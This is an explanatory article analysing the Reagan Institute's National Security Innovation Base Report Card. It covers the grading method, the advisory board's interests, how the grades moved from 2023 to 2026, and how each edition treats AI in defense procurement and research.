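# The Reagan Institute's National Security Innovation Base Report Card

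## What is the report card, and how are its grades made?

The National Security Innovation Base Report Card grades the system that turns American research, capital and industry into military capability. The Ronald Reagan Institute publishes it each March. The Institute is the Washington office of the Ronald Reagan Presidential Foundation, a nonprofit that Reagan created to carry on his legacy and that calls itself non-partisan. The consulting firm McKinsey & Company supplies the data. Each of the four editions published from 2023 to 2026 grades ten parts of the system, including military procurement and the supply of engineers and welders, from A to F.

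### Where the idea came from

According to the Reagan Institute's *National Security Innovation Base Report Card* (2024), the concept of a "national security innovation base" (NSIB) emerged in the first Trump administration's 2017 National Security Strategy. The Pentagon's subsequent National Defense Strategy also stressed it, as the trade publication Inside Defense noted. The older term "defense industrial base" usually means weapons makers and their suppliers. The NSIB also includes government laboratories, universities, venture capital, commercial technology firms and the innovation systems of allies.

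The Reagan Institute took up the idea after its 2018 defense forum. It brought together public officials, industry executives and other prominent figures to work out what technology and skilled people the country needed, according to its *Task Force on Technology and Workforce* page. The group's report, *The Contest for Innovation* (2019), defined the NSIB as the whole ecosystem of money, research, policy and people "that turns ideas into innovations" and discoveries into products that protect national security.

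The task force justified such a wide definition by pointing to a change in where new technology comes from. Cutting-edge technology used to start in government programs for military use and then spread to civilians. By 2019, the task force argued, the flow had reversed, and many of the most important technologies came from companies with no history of military work. China had a policy for this, "military–civil fusion", under which the state directs companies, universities and arms makers toward shared goals. The American equivalent was strong in most of its parts, but the task force called it "loosely federated and largely uncoordinated by the government".

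The study's remedies were mostly organizational. Breaking Defense's *Eye On China, Reagan Study Calls For Major Defense Base Push* (2019) highlighted a proposed interagency committee to coordinate financial support and a "STEM Corps" that would give free tuition to students who went on to national security jobs. Defense News' *Here are five ambitious steps to grow the defense innovation base* (2019) quoted Roger Zakheim, who heads the Institute, telling reporters that whether officials adopted his group's framework or another, "the government needs to be organized around the innovation base".

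A standing program on the NSIB followed in 2022, and the first report card came out in March 2023. The Reagan Institute's *National Security Innovation Base Report Card* (2023) gives a reason for grading: reforms and new investments had accumulated, but nobody had measured their combined effect. It grades several weaknesses from the 2019 report, including an aging workforce, unfunded government priorities, and poor protection of research.

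### The ten indicators

The Institute grades ten "indicators". Three are "outputs", the results a healthy system should produce, and seven are "inputs" that drive those results. The current set dates from 2025, when an indicator on manufacturing replaced one on coordination between federal, state and local government.

| Kind | Indicator | What the Institute grades |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Defense Modernization | Whether new technology reaches the armed forces quickly and in quantity |
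| Output | Innovation Leadership | The quality of US research and its commercial use, and the country's place in global knowledge networks |
| Output | Pull-Through for Broader National Priorities | What national security innovation does for the wider economy and the rest of government |
| Input | Customer Clarity | Whether the government, as the buyer, makes plain what it wants and backs it with money and usable purchasing routes |
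| Input | Innovation Capital | The supply of public and private money, plus facilities and other infrastructure |
| Input | Private Sector Innovator Base | The breadth and inventiveness of the companies, from old contractors to startups and cloud providers |
| Input | Public and Civil Innovation Base | Research at government labs, federally funded centers and universities, and how well they protect it |
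| Input | Manufacturing Capacity and Industrial Base | Factories and supply chains, and their ability to withstand shocks |
| Input | International Alliances and Partnerships | How closely the United States and its partners link their technology work |
| Input | Talent Base | The pipeline of American and foreign-born workers in relevant fields |

The report card separates inputs from results because inputs can grow without producing results. In 2023 the Reagan Institute observed that many policies of the previous decade had aimed at inputs, whether or not results followed. Venture funding, for example, is an input, and it can rise for years without soldiers receiving anything new.

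### From data points to a letter

The method has six steps. The team chooses indicators, writes questions and criteria for each, picks metrics for each criterion, assigns grades, drafts recommendations, and updates the report card the next year. A criterion is a separately graded test under an indicator. The 2025 and 2026 editions have 23 criteria, two or three per indicator.

In the 2025 edition, for example, the Reagan Institute graded the Private Sector Innovator Base indicator on two criteria. The first, whether the system has enough breadth and depth to produce innovation, got an A-. The institute saw good news in Pentagon awards to the top ten defense tech companies (newer, mostly venture-backed military suppliers), which rose 72% to $2.5 billion. It saw bad news in the 64% of publicly held component suppliers that showed falling revenue or moderate to high financial risk. The second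 criterion, whether companies innovate before the government orders anything, got a B-. Anduril and others were building products at their own risk, which was a plus, but research spending at the five largest primes (the big traditional contractors, such as Lockheed Martin) had grown 3.6% a year, compared with 4.7% across US industry. The indicator as a whole got a B+.

Each data point carries a plus or a minus. The Institute does not say how many pluses make a B, or how it sets a large plus against a small minus. What it does publish is a rubric for the letters:

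- **A:** the best performance in the world, living up to US potential.
- **B:** several key strengths, with some room for growth.
- **C:** vulnerabilities or inconsistencies, with a flat or declining trend.
- **D:** major continuing vulnerabilities that significantly undermine the health of the system.
- **F:** a catastrophic weakness that will do major damage to American technical, military or economic leadership unless someone addresses it.

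The rubric defines only whole letters, although most of the grades carry a plus or a minus. Its definition of a C describes a direction as well as a level. Since 2024, the Institute has also said that a lack of substantive change may lower a grade, so a grade can drop in a year when nothing got worse. An arrow beside each grade shows the trend separately, and the arrow's meaning has changed since the first edition.

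The indicators do not always use separate data. In 2025, an estimate that China has about 230 times the shipbuilding capacity of the United States appeared under both Defense Modernization and Manufacturing Capacity, which each got a D.

The report card grades only the United States and uses China as a benchmark. According to the method note, the grading includes a comparison "where appropriate" with US potential, other countries, or both. The importance of this comparison varies a lot by indicator. The 2025 manufacturing grade relied heavily on comparison with China, which had 31.6% of world manufacturing output in 2023, while the United States had 15.9%. The evidence for Pull-Through was almost all domestic, such as the aerospace and defense industry's 1.6% share of GDP. The grades, such as the A- for American research and the D for American manufacturing, therefore don't show what China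 would have scored.

### Is there a formula?

If the Institute has a formula for combining the criterion grades into an overall grade, it is not visible. A simple test is to average the criterion grades on the usual American grade-point scale, though the Institute does not claim to use it. The scale gives 3.7 points for an A-, 3.3 for a B+, 3.0 for a B, 2.7 for a B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C and 1.7 for a C-. If the overall grade were an average, it should match the letter nearest the result, which it sometimes does in the 2025 edition.

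| Indicator, 2025 | Criterion grades | Average | Nearest letter | Published grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private Sector Innovator Base | A-, B- | 3.20 | B+ | B+ |
| International Alliances and Partnerships | C+, C- | 2.00 | C | C |
| Innovation Capital | A-, B+, C+ | 3.10 | B | B+ |
| Pull-Through | B+, C | 2.65 | B- | B |
| Public/Civil Innovation Base | B, C- | 2.35 | C+ | C |

Pull-Through's published grade is higher than its average and Public/Civil's is lower, so always rounding up or always rounding down cannot explain both. The plus signs that mark favorable data points sit close to the criterion grades, so Public/Civil's B is easy to misread as a B+. That mistake would raise Public/Civil's average to 2.5, further above its published C.

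Unequal weights could explain the overall grades, but only if they differed between indicators. For Pull-Through to get a B, its first criterion (effects on the economy) would need about two-thirds of the weight or more. For Public/Civil to get a C, its first criterion (research funding and its fit with national security priorities) could have no more than about a third. The Reagan Institute publishes no weights. In the 2026 edition, it again gave Pull-Through a B+ and a C on the criteria and a B overall, which fits either a stable private weighting or a judgment carried over from the year before.

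Judgment seems the more likely explanation. The Institute calls the grades a "holistic" assessment that combines quantitative and qualitative analysis. That is a reasonable method, but it limits how precisely the grades should be read. The 2025 edition gives Talent Base a C- in the summary table and a C on the Talent Base page, and it gives one Customer Clarity criterion an F-, which is below the lowest grade in the rubric. A difference of a third of a letter grade is probably not meaningful.

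### Who makes it

Zakheim leads the team with Rachel Hoff, the Institute's policy director. Eric Snelgrove has been the outside subject expert on all four editions; NTD's *Reagan Institute's First National Security Innovation Base Summit Discusses Technology Ecosystem* listed him as chief executive of Revere Federal Strategies. McKinsey, the "knowledge partner", provides what the Institute calls the fact base. The team also interviews current and former leaders in government and business, and an advisory board comments on the assessment, findings and recommendations.

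Most of the board works in or around the industry that the report card assesses. Of the 24 members in 2026, 20 are listed with companies, investors, consultancies or a trade association. They include Trae Stephens, co-founder and executive chairman of Anduril; Samantha Clark, a senior counselor at Palantir; and Chris Power, chief executive of Hadrian. Those three companies are among the 15 defense tech firms in that edition's key chart. Together, the 15 firms received 0.8% of the Pentagon's contract obligations (money legally committed) in fiscal 2025, or $4.3 billion of $506.2 billion. The Reagan Institute presents this small share as a sign that the federal budget is "misaligned". It also recommends that Congress expand advance purchase commitments, partly to reduce the financing risk for such suppliers.

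The report card treats the present share as too small, and some of its advisers stand to gain from a larger one. Their interest does not make the 0.8% figure wrong, and the share is small. Whether it is *too* small depends on what those companies can deliver and what the Pentagon would have to give up to buy it.

Other board members have different interests. They include executives from Boeing and the shipbuilder HII, the head of government relations at the Association of American Universities, and McKinsey partner Dale Swartz. A seat on the board does not keep a company from being criticized, since the 2026 edition names Boeing among the five prime contractors whose research spending grows more slowly than industry's. Still, nearly all the advisers would welcome more spending on some part of the system, and none comes from a budget watchdog. Joe Lonsdale, a venture investor, is both an adviser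 and a trustee of the Reagan Foundation. Six of the 2026 advisers, including Stephens and Clark, had been members, advisers or briefers of the 2019 task force, which suggests a fairly stable group.

The Institute describes the board as "bipartisan and cross-sector". This is fair, but it addresses party more than financial interests, since members of different parties can hold shares in the same company. The 2023, 2025 and 2026 editions don't give a rule for recusal or record which comments changed a grade. The Institute's source lists are a better safeguard, because they let readers see who supplied what. For example, the economic figures under Pull-Through come partly from the Aerospace Industries Association, whose chief executive, Eric Fanning, sits on the board, and Anduril is the source for its own $1 billion factory in Ohio.

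### Which data can outsiders check?

Much of the evidence is public and comes from the Government Accountability Office (Congress's auditor), the National Science Foundation, the US Geological Survey and the government's contract database. The 2026 edition names the 15 companies in its key chart, so a patient reader could rebuild the chart from contract records. Other figures require a subscription, mainly the venture capital totals from PitchBook and the job-posting data from Lightcast.

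McKinsey's own data were most prominent in the first edition. A dataset called Radar by McKinsey was the source for the finding that only five of 14 priority technologies had an existing procurement pathway, and for the estimate that about $34 billion of the Pentagon's 2022 research budget went to "breakthrough" innovation. A proprietary McKinsey platform with records on more than 500 million professionals showed that the defense sector was losing workers to technology firms. Outsiders cannot check any of these findings, and the $34 billion estimate depends on what McKinsey chose to count as "breakthrough." The same edition bases its list of five non-financial obstacles for new companies on interviews with unnamed experts.

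The 2026 source list includes one McKinsey dataset, the "McKinsey FY25 Budget Analysis", cited next to PitchBook for figures on private investment. The 2025 list had none. Two other links in the 2026 list, for a LexisNexis patent study and a semiconductor industry report, lead to files on McKinsey's internal systems, so readers have to find those documents elsewhere to check the figures.

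## How have the grades moved since 2023, and why?

The Institute has graded nine indicators in all four editions. Four grades were higher in 2026 than in 2023, three were lower, and two were the same. Each edition mostly covers the year before, so the 2026 grades mostly describe 2025.

| Indicator | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Modernization | C | D | D | D |
| Innovation Leadership | A- | A- | A- | B+ |
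| Pull-Through for Broader National Priorities | B- | B | B | B |
| Customer Clarity | D | D | D+ | B- |
| Innovation Capital | B- | B | B+ | B+ |
| Private Sector Innovator Base | B | B | B+ | A- |
| Public/Civil Innovation Base | B- | C+ | C | C- |
| Government Alignment (until 2024) | C | C+ | – | – |
| Manufacturing Capacity and Industrial Base (from 2025) | – | – | D | D+ |
| International Alliances and Partnerships | C- | C | C | C- |
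| Talent Base | D+ | D | C- | D+ |

Of the two grades printed for Talent Base in 2025, the table uses the C-, which the Reagan Institute repeated a year later.

The Institute gives no grade for the system as a whole, but on the usual grade-point scale the nine continuing indicators average 2.3 in 2023 and 2.4 in 2026, a C+ in both years. The gain comes from one indicator, Customer Clarity. The other eight together fell by about a tenth of a point.

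### Private strength, public weakness

In 2025 the Reagan Institute described a system that "increasingly operates at two speeds," with companies and investors moving quickly while the government made limited progress in modernizing. The grades fit that description fairly well. Over the four editions, the grade for Private Sector Innovator Base rose from B to A- and the grade for Innovation Capital rose from B- to B+. The grade for Public/Civil Innovation Base, which covers government labs and universities, fell by a third of a letter grade every year.

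The key chart in the 2026 edition tracks 15 defense tech companies over three fiscal years to show how much of the private growth has turned into government business.

| Pentagon contract obligations | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 defense tech companies | $1.8B | $3.7B | $4.3B |
| All contractors | $472.2B | $456.9B | $506.2B |
| Share of the 15 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

The 15 companies' share doubled in fiscal 2024 but hardly moved the next year, when obligations to them grew 16% and the total grew 11%. SpaceX, Palantir and Anduril received 84% of the group's money in fiscal 2025, which left roughly $0.7 billion for the other twelve.

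The Reagan Institute put the combined value of the top three newer companies at $876 billion in January 2026, more than that of the five largest primes, although those primes received 42 times as much in Pentagon obligations as all 15 newer companies. This doesn't prove that the Pentagon buys too little from the newer companies, because share prices reflect investors' hopes for future sales, and part of SpaceX's and Palantir's value comes from civilian customers.

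The private sector's A- is due mostly to newer companies. Its grade for innovating ahead of government orders rose from B- to A- in 2026, based partly on a large unmanned vessel that the startup Saronic was building for commercial and military use. The Institute found that prime contractors' research spending grew 3.0% a year, compared with 4.9% across US industry, a wider gap than in the previous edition. Smaller suppliers appeared financially healthier, but 50% of the publicly held ones still had falling revenue or moderate to high financial risk, down from 64%.

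Federal research spending for fiscal 2025 was an estimated $197 billion, up 1.5% before inflation but down about 1% after it. The American lead over China in government-funded research shrank from 66% in 2010 to 15%. The Institute considers private money unlikely to fill the gap, because investors prefer technology that is close to sale. In 2025, late-stage venture investment in defense tech grew 89%, while seed funding, the first money a startup raises, fell 58%.

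The private strength shown in the grades, however, is limited to investors and a fairly small group of new companies. Talent Base and Manufacturing both got a D+ in 2026, and much of the evidence for those indicators is about private employers and factories. Annual staff turnover in aerospace and defense, not counting retirements, reached 17%, up from 13% in the previous edition and more than four times the national average. The government also made hiring harder. Approvals of H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled foreign workers, fell from about 139,000 to 113,000 in a year, and the criterion on foreign talent slipped to D-.

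### The jump in Customer Clarity

Customer Clarity, which grades the government as a buyer, rose from D+ to B- in 2026. This four-step rise was the largest one-year change for any indicator. Its three criteria moved very unevenly.

| Criterion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government communicates its technology priorities | C+ | B- | B | B+ |
| It provides sufficient and stable funding | F | F- | F- | B |
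| Fast purchasing routes exist and officials use them | C- | C- | C- | C+ |
| Overall | D | D | D+ | B- |

Priorities became clearer. The Pentagon cut its list of critical technologies from 14 to six and put its scattered innovation offices under its chief technology officer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced an overhaul of purchasing that favors speed and commercial products. These changes support modest rises in the first and third criteria. But about three-quarters of the total gain in criterion grades came from the funding grade, which rose from below the bottom of the rubric to a B in one year.

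The earlier failing grades were mostly for late budgets. In 2023 the Reagan Institute counted 1,500 days under continuing resolutions since 2010. When Inside Defense reported the F- in March 2024, Congress was still finishing the fiscal 2024 budget, with the fiscal year nearly half over. The Reagan Institute estimated that the delay had set back the Air Force's program for drones that fly alongside fighters by a year. A year later it gave another F-, noting 174 days under continuing resolutions in fiscal 2024 and only one full, on-time appropriation since 2011.

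Funding delays continued in 2025. Alongside the B, the Reagan Institute reported a 43-day government shutdown that halted most new contract awards, delayed major programs and let federal research grants for small businesses lapse. Appropriations had been late in 14 of the previous 15 years. The Pentagon had also sent Congress its fiscal 2026 request without the usual five-year spending plan, which is one of the main ways suppliers learn what the military plans to buy.

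The amount of defense funding changed. Congress provided $839 billion in base defense funding for fiscal 2026, plus $150 billion through a separate budget law, most of which was for the same year. Some suppliers also got longer commitments. Lockheed Martin signed a seven-year agreement to make more PAC-3 interceptor missiles, and RTX signed five agreements of up to seven years for other munitions.

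In GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026), Hoff, the Institute's policy director, said the B- also reflects "the stated intent", from purchasing reform to policy changes, as well as fiscal 2026 appropriations and "signaling on FY27 appropriations". The signaling was a call for a $1.5 trillion defense budget.

There is a decent case for this. The indicator is about the "demand signal", and a signal can be useful before any money arrives. A company deciding whether to build a factory cares what the Pentagon plans to buy in three years. The criterion also covers both sufficient and stable funding, and funding plainly became more sufficient.

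Intent already has its own criterion, which rose to B+. If intent also lifted the funding grade, the Institute counted it twice. A proposed budget is weak evidence of stable funding, since Congress can change it or pass it late. The Institute listed the $1.5 trillion among the things it would look for in 2026, and the first challenge in its recommendations was a "lack of multi-year demand signals". Both are hard to reconcile with a B for sufficient and stable funding.

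The earlier grades also gave less weight to intent. In 2024 the Reagan Institute praised several promising Pentagon initiatives but concluded that Congress's failure to pass a budget had "largely" negated them. In 2026 good intentions and more money outweighed a late budget and a shutdown. If funding had stayed at F, the three criteria would have averaged about a C. The overall grade would probably have been lower, because in 2025 an F- pulled a B and a C- down to a D+.

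The criterion also covers whether the government makes "needed tradeoffs", which a larger budget can postpone. Kosiak (2026), in *The President’s $1.5 Trillion Pentagon Budget Will Not Make the Country Safer*, published by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argued that the proposal failed to match resources to strategy and invited waste. People who want a bigger military will disagree. Still, suppliers can't tell from a call for more money which older programs the Pentagon will give up to pay for new ones.

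The B- is a reasonable grade for what the Pentagon says it wants, but it looks too high for what suppliers can count on.

### Why Defense Modernization is still a D

Defense Modernization, the grade for getting new technology to the armed forces, fell from C to D in 2024 and has stayed there.

The Reagan Institute attributed the drop mainly to the Pentagon's failure to announce new programs of record for its priority technologies. Without a program of record, a successful prototype has no regular place in the budget. The 25 companies that had won the most small-business research grants, some of them over $100 million, had received less than $500,000 in follow-on Pentagon awards. Major weapons programs had also slowed. Good news included a 46% rise in the use of "other transactions", flexible agreements that avoid many normal purchasing rules, but these mostly help companies build prototypes,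 which were not in short supply.

By 2026 the Reagan Institute had more examples of new equipment in the field. The military took the LUCAS attack drone from concept to use in under 18 months, and the Space Force launched the first 21 satellites of a new communications network. The grade for modern ways of buying rose to C-. But the average delay in delivering an F-35 fighter grew from 61 days in 2023 to 238 in 2024. The Institute also reported a 10% success rate for American drones on the front line in Ukraine, compared with 90% for Ukrainian drones that cost far less. The difference is very large, though the exact figures deserve caution because success rates depend heavily on the mission and on enemy jamming.

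Two of the minuses are arguable. The Army canceled the M10 Booker, a light tank, after spending more than $1.1 billion on it, and the Navy canceled a hypersonic missile because of rising costs. The Institute counted both as setbacks, and they were in the sense that soldiers and sailors got nothing for the money. But Customer Clarity is also supposed to reward tradeoffs such as canceling a weapon that costs too much or no longer fits the need.

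The government got a B- as a buyer but a D for what it has bought. The obvious explanation is that most of the reforms dated from 2025 and weapons take years to build. Zakheim took roughly this view when he told GovCIO Media that the new policies and budget plans "can ultimately drive defense modernization". Hoff added that industry, Congress and the Pentagon still struggle to agree on what modernization should produce.

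The Replicator program gives reason to doubt that a strong signal from the Pentagon reliably leads to better equipment. Replicator was a Pentagon effort to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones, and in 2024 the Reagan Institute called the coming year a "litmus test" for it and similar programs. In 2025 the Institute found that Replicator had delivered pilot capabilities but had no guaranteed funding beyond that year. By 2026 the program had a new name and was still at an early stage, with delays and little public information about results.

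### How comparable are the four years?

Some of the movement in the grades comes from changes to the report card itself. The trend arrow beside each grade covered about five years in the first edition, in 2023, and has covered one year since, so the 2023 arrows aren't directly comparable with later ones.

The Reagan Institute lowered its Defense Modernization grade from C to D in 2024, the same year it introduced a rule that a lack of progress can lower a grade. It also changed its evidence. In 2023 it had looked at military readiness, including how many fighter aircraft were available to fly, but in 2024 it relied mostly on purchasing data. The drop therefore reflects worse performance, different evidence and a tougher rule, and no one outside the Institute can tell how much each contributed.

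The rule may also explain part of the steady decline in Public/Civil Innovation Base. That category's criterion on whether labs produce useful advances and protect their research fell from C in 2024 to C- in 2025 and D+ in 2026. In all three years the Institute cited the same $600 billion estimate of Chinese theft of American intellectual property. It also had new evidence, such as a House committee's finding of about 150 risky partnerships between American universities and institutions tied to China's military. But the data don't show that theft keeps growing, even though the grade fell.

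An overall grade can rise even when none of its criterion grades do. Innovation Capital's criterion grades were A-, B and C in both 2023 and 2024, but its overall grade rose from B- to B in a year when venture investment in defense tech had fallen 35%.

The biggest break in the series came in 2025, when Manufacturing Capacity, graded D, replaced Government Alignment, which had a C+. Manufacturing was probably the more important subject, but its lower grade held down the overall result. The nine continuing indicators improved that year, while a simple average of all ten stayed at 2.2.

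The Reagan Institute changed two other indicators in the same edition:

- Private Sector Innovator Base had a criterion on whether companies could withstand shocks and foreign competition, which got a C+ in 2024, partly because of dependence on Chinese materials. The Institute replaced it with the criterion on innovating ahead of demand and moved much of the supply chain evidence to Manufacturing. Some of the rise from B to A- therefore comes from grading the companies on something else.
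- Defense Modernization gained a third criterion, on producing equipment quickly and in quantity. It got a D- in 2026. Without it, the average of the other two would have been a D+.

The figures behind the grades aren't always consistent between editions. In 2023 the Reagan Institute put venture investment in defense tech at nearly $11 billion for 2021, but the 2026 edition gives $43 billion for the same year. Both figures use PitchBook data, so the definition of "defense tech" has probably widened a great deal. The 2026 definition is broad enough that the Institute reports its 2025 total both with and without OpenAI.

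Contract figures also can't be compared across editions. According to the 2025 edition, the top ten defense tech companies received $2.5 billion in 2024. In the 2026 chart, the top three alone received about 0.7% of fiscal 2024 obligations, or roughly $3.2 billion. The doubling between fiscal 2023 and 2025 is safe to use because all three years come from one chart, but adding the earlier edition's numbers would create a false trend.

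Delivery times for new weapons are the easiest figures to misread. The Institute has taken them from sources including the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

| Edition | Time | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 7 years | Cycle time of major programs, averaged over 20 years | CSIS |
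| 2025 | 16 years | Average time to deliver a new operational capability | CSIS |
| 2025 | 10 years | Average development cycle of major programs | GAO |
| 2026 | Nearly 12 years | Average time for major programs to deliver an initial capability | GAO and press reports |

The headline delivery times of 7, 16 and then 12 years measure different things, so they don't show that delivery times more than doubled and then improved. The 10-year and nearly 12-year figures come closest to a consistent series. The Reagan Institute itself compares them and reports that the average grew by 18 months, which means delivery slowed even though the headline number fell from 16 to 12.

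The choice of figure also affects the comparison with China. In 2025 the Institute wrote that the United States takes more than twice as long as China to deliver a new capability, 16 years compared with seven. Using the GAO's figure of 10 years, which appears on the same page, would reduce the American lag from nine years to three, assuming that the Chinese figure measures the same process.

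## What has each edition said about AI?

AI has never had its own grade in the report card. The Reagan Institute instead uses it as evidence for other grades. For example, a count of American AI models appears under Innovation Leadership, and a new Pentagon chatbot service appears under Defense Modernization. AI came up under seven of the ten indicators in 2023, and by 2026 it came up under all of them except Public/Civil Innovation Base.

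### 2023: a commercial technology with no clear route into the military

The 2023 report card treated AI mainly as a procurement problem. It found no clear path to a program of record for most of the government's priority technologies, and it singled out fields that commercial companies lead, such as AI, microelectronics and biotechnology. The Pentagon has less market power in these fields than it had during the Cold War, when it was a big enough customer to steer industry.

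Planned funding also looked small. AI and autonomy were among the priorities due to receive about $5 billion or less in early-stage research funding through 2027, while about $105 billion was going to other things, such as upgrades of existing platforms. The $5 billion figure, from McKinsey's Radar dataset, may understate the total because the Pentagon also funds AI within the budgets of larger programs, as the Institute reported two years later.

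Only 1% of the primes' staff worked in AI or machine learning, according to a McKinsey analysis of LinkedIn profiles. The Institute gave no matching figure for technology companies, and a company that builds ships or jet engines will always employ many people who don't write software. The Institute never repeated the count, so the report card doesn't show whether the primes have hired more AI staff since. It also cited a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence that a talent shortage in the Pentagon was the greatest obstacle to being "AI-ready by 2025", but the 2025 edition doesn't return to that deadline.

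The edition reported that the United States had more AI companies than China, but that China had produced 30,000 AI patents by 2018, more than 2.5 times the American number. The Institute recommended "bigger, bolder bets" on AI, autonomy and space, without naming an amount. The edition doesn't mention language models, although ChatGPT had come out a few months earlier.

### 2024: "a breakout year"

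A year later the Reagan Institute called 2023 "a breakout year for American leadership in artificial intelligence". Its main evidence was older than that. Of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022, 78 had American authors, up from 68 in 2020, and 27 had Chinese authors. (The two add up to more than 100, presumably because some papers had authors in both countries.)

The other evidence was the growth of OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama, two families of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. On its summary page, the Institute described "exponential growth" in their performance, but on the details page it described exponential growth in their parameter size and training data, which are measures of size rather than performance.

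The Institute also warned of a growing gap between frontier technology and its use on physical problems, such as fragile supply chains and slow weapons production. This warning has held up better than the praise.

The Institute also judged that China had not made a breakthrough in AI chips, and it credited American export restrictions for this. But Chinese developers were still announcing new models built on the slower chips that the restrictions allowed. Over roughly the next year, the best Chinese models nearly caught up with the best American ones despite China's slow progress on chips.

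The Institute counted state AI legislation as a minus because the bills overlapped and would have set up separate regulatory systems. Legislators in 31 states introduced more than 190 AI bills in 2023, up from about 40 the year before. None of the edition's recommendations named AI. The closest were to fully fund the Replicator drone program and to let commercial software companies keep their intellectual property when they sell to the Pentagon.

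### 2025: a large lead and some shaky numbers

The 2025 edition was the first to use the AI Index, an annual survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). The index counts "notable" models, which are those its compilers consider significant. American developers had 61, Chinese developers 15 and French developers eight. A summary from Fudan University dates the American and Chinese counts to 2023, so they were more than a year old when the report card came out.

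The Institute also reported that the United States had 72 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023, which it called a 1% increase. Its previous edition gave 78 for 2022, so by its own figures the count fell by six. The two editions cite different articles, and a change of method may explain the drop, but 72 is not a 1% increase from 78. The United States had a large lead by either figure. Nine of the ten most-cited institutions were American universities or companies, and Meta produced the three most-cited papers.

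Chinese inventors filed more than 38,000 patents on generative AI from 2014 to 2023, six times the American total. This is weaker evidence of innovation than it may seem, because filing a patent doesn't require a useful invention. The Institute's 2023 edition quoted a Chinese official who called 90% of Chinese patents "trash".

The 2025 report card mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of cheap and capable models, only in passing, alongside the patents. Yet DeepSeek's R1 model had briefly matched the top American model in February 2025, a month before the report card came out, according to The Next Web (2026). The grade for Innovation Leadership stayed at A- that year.

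The supercomputer figures are also doubtful. In 2025 the Institute wrote that the Top500 list, a ranking of the world's fastest machines, included no Chinese systems in 2024. In 2026 it wrote that China's participation "has been decreasing", but it counted 47 Chinese systems on the June 2025 list, which would be an increase if the earlier zero were right.

Under Customer Clarity, the Institute looked at who controls the Pentagon's AI money. It found $1.8 billion for AI in unclassified budget lines for fiscal 2025, of which $1.1 billion sat inside larger programs, outside the direct oversight of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office. The Institute counted this as a weakness, which is fair if the aim is to know what the Pentagon spends on AI or to stop two offices from buying the same thing. But the team that builds a weapon may know better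 than a central office what AI it needs, and the Institute gave no evidence that money outside the CDAO's direct oversight produced worse results.

The clearest error is in a large callout, which gives 45 as the number of states that "have enacted their own AI regulatory legislation". According to the next page, 45 states *introduced* AI bills, about 700 in all, and 113 of the bills became law. The report card doesn't give the number of states that passed one.

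Two of the Institute's six recommendations that year were about unmanned and autonomous systems. One asked Congress to require unmanned, optionally manned or autonomous capabilities in "all applicable" new research and procurement programs. The other asked the Pentagon to buy unmanned systems as a service, so that troops could train with them and developers could improve them quickly. The requirement would create demand for autonomy very quickly, but its effect depends almost entirely on what counts as "applicable", which the Institute did not define.

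### 2026: AI for 3 million people

By 2026 the Reagan Institute could cite an AI service already in use, GenAI.mil, which offers commercial language models for unclassified work. The Pentagon had opened it to more than 3 million personnel, but the Institute didn't report how many of them used it or whether it helped them. The service had been running for only about three months, so good data may not have existed yet.

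The report card counted GenAI.mil as a plus under its criterion on producing modern capabilities quickly and in quantity, but still gave that criterion a D-. That seems right, because an AI assistant can speed up office work across the whole Pentagon without putting any new weapons in the field.

The CDAO had also given contracts to four leading AI companies, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with ceilings of $200 million each. The Institute listed these contracts first among its evidence that the office was "deploying capital at scale". But a ceiling is the most the government may spend, and the CDAO's obligations for all of fiscal 2025 were $170 million, less than the ceiling of any one contract. The office announced the contracts in July 2025, with under three months of the fiscal year left, so low spending by then is no surprise. Obligations had still grown about fourfold in a year,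 which is better evidence of progress than the ceilings.

The office's place in the Pentagon hierarchy had changed twice in three years, which the Institute said made its role less clear. The latest move put it under the research chief, closer to DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, where about 70% of programs benefit from AI.

According to the 2026 edition, AI's share of defense tech venture capital rose from 72% in 2024 to 82% in 2025. The 2025 edition, however, gave the 2024 share as 55%.

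| AI's share of defense tech venture capital | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 edition | 44% | 55% | – |
| 2026 edition | – | 72% | 82% |

The total for 2024 works out to about $31 billion in both editions, so the Institute probably changed what it counts as AI. In 2026 it wrote of "AI and AI-adjacent companies", which would include more firms. The rise within each edition is usable, but at least 17 of the 27 points between 55% and 82% come from the revision, not from one year's growth.

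### Why Innovation Leadership fell to a B+

The Innovation Leadership grade changed for the first time in 2026, falling from A- to B+. The criterion grades suggest that the cause was something other than AI, although the Institute's summary named AI as one of the areas where China was "rapidly closing the gap".

| Criterion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge output and technical standards | B+ | B+ | B | B |
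| Citations and research universities | A | A | A | B+ |
| Overall | A- | A- | A- | B+ |

The data on AI models fall under the first criterion, whose grade stayed at B. The United States had 40 notable models, China 15 and Europe three. The American count was a third lower than in the previous edition, though fewer models doesn't necessarily mean weaker ones. The performance gap between American and Chinese models had shrunk from 9.3% to 1.7%. Google and OpenAI had seven notable models each, and Alibaba had six.

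The Institute also reported that 60% of Chinese employees used AI weekly, compared with 37% of American employees. It claimed that US hardware powers more than 90% of Chinese language models, but that figure appears only in the summary, and the details page has no source for it.

The second criterion lowered the overall grade. China had 42 of the top 100 universities for research output, and the United States had 36. Eight of the ten leading institutions in the Nature Index, which tracks papers in high-quality journals, were Chinese. In research on detecting and tracking hypersonic weapons, China's share of the best papers was 60 percentage points higher than the United States' share.

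Dropping an AI measure probably explains some of this criterion's fall from A to B+. In 2025 the citation evidence was mostly about AI research, where Americans were far ahead. In 2026 the Institute dropped the count of most-cited AI papers and relied on broader measures of science, where China does much better.

The university figures have a similar problem. In 2023 the Institute counted 38 American and seven Chinese universities in a global top 100. The American number has hardly changed since, while the Chinese number has risen sixfold in three years. That rise is almost certainly due more to a different ranking than to 35 more Chinese universities becoming world-class.

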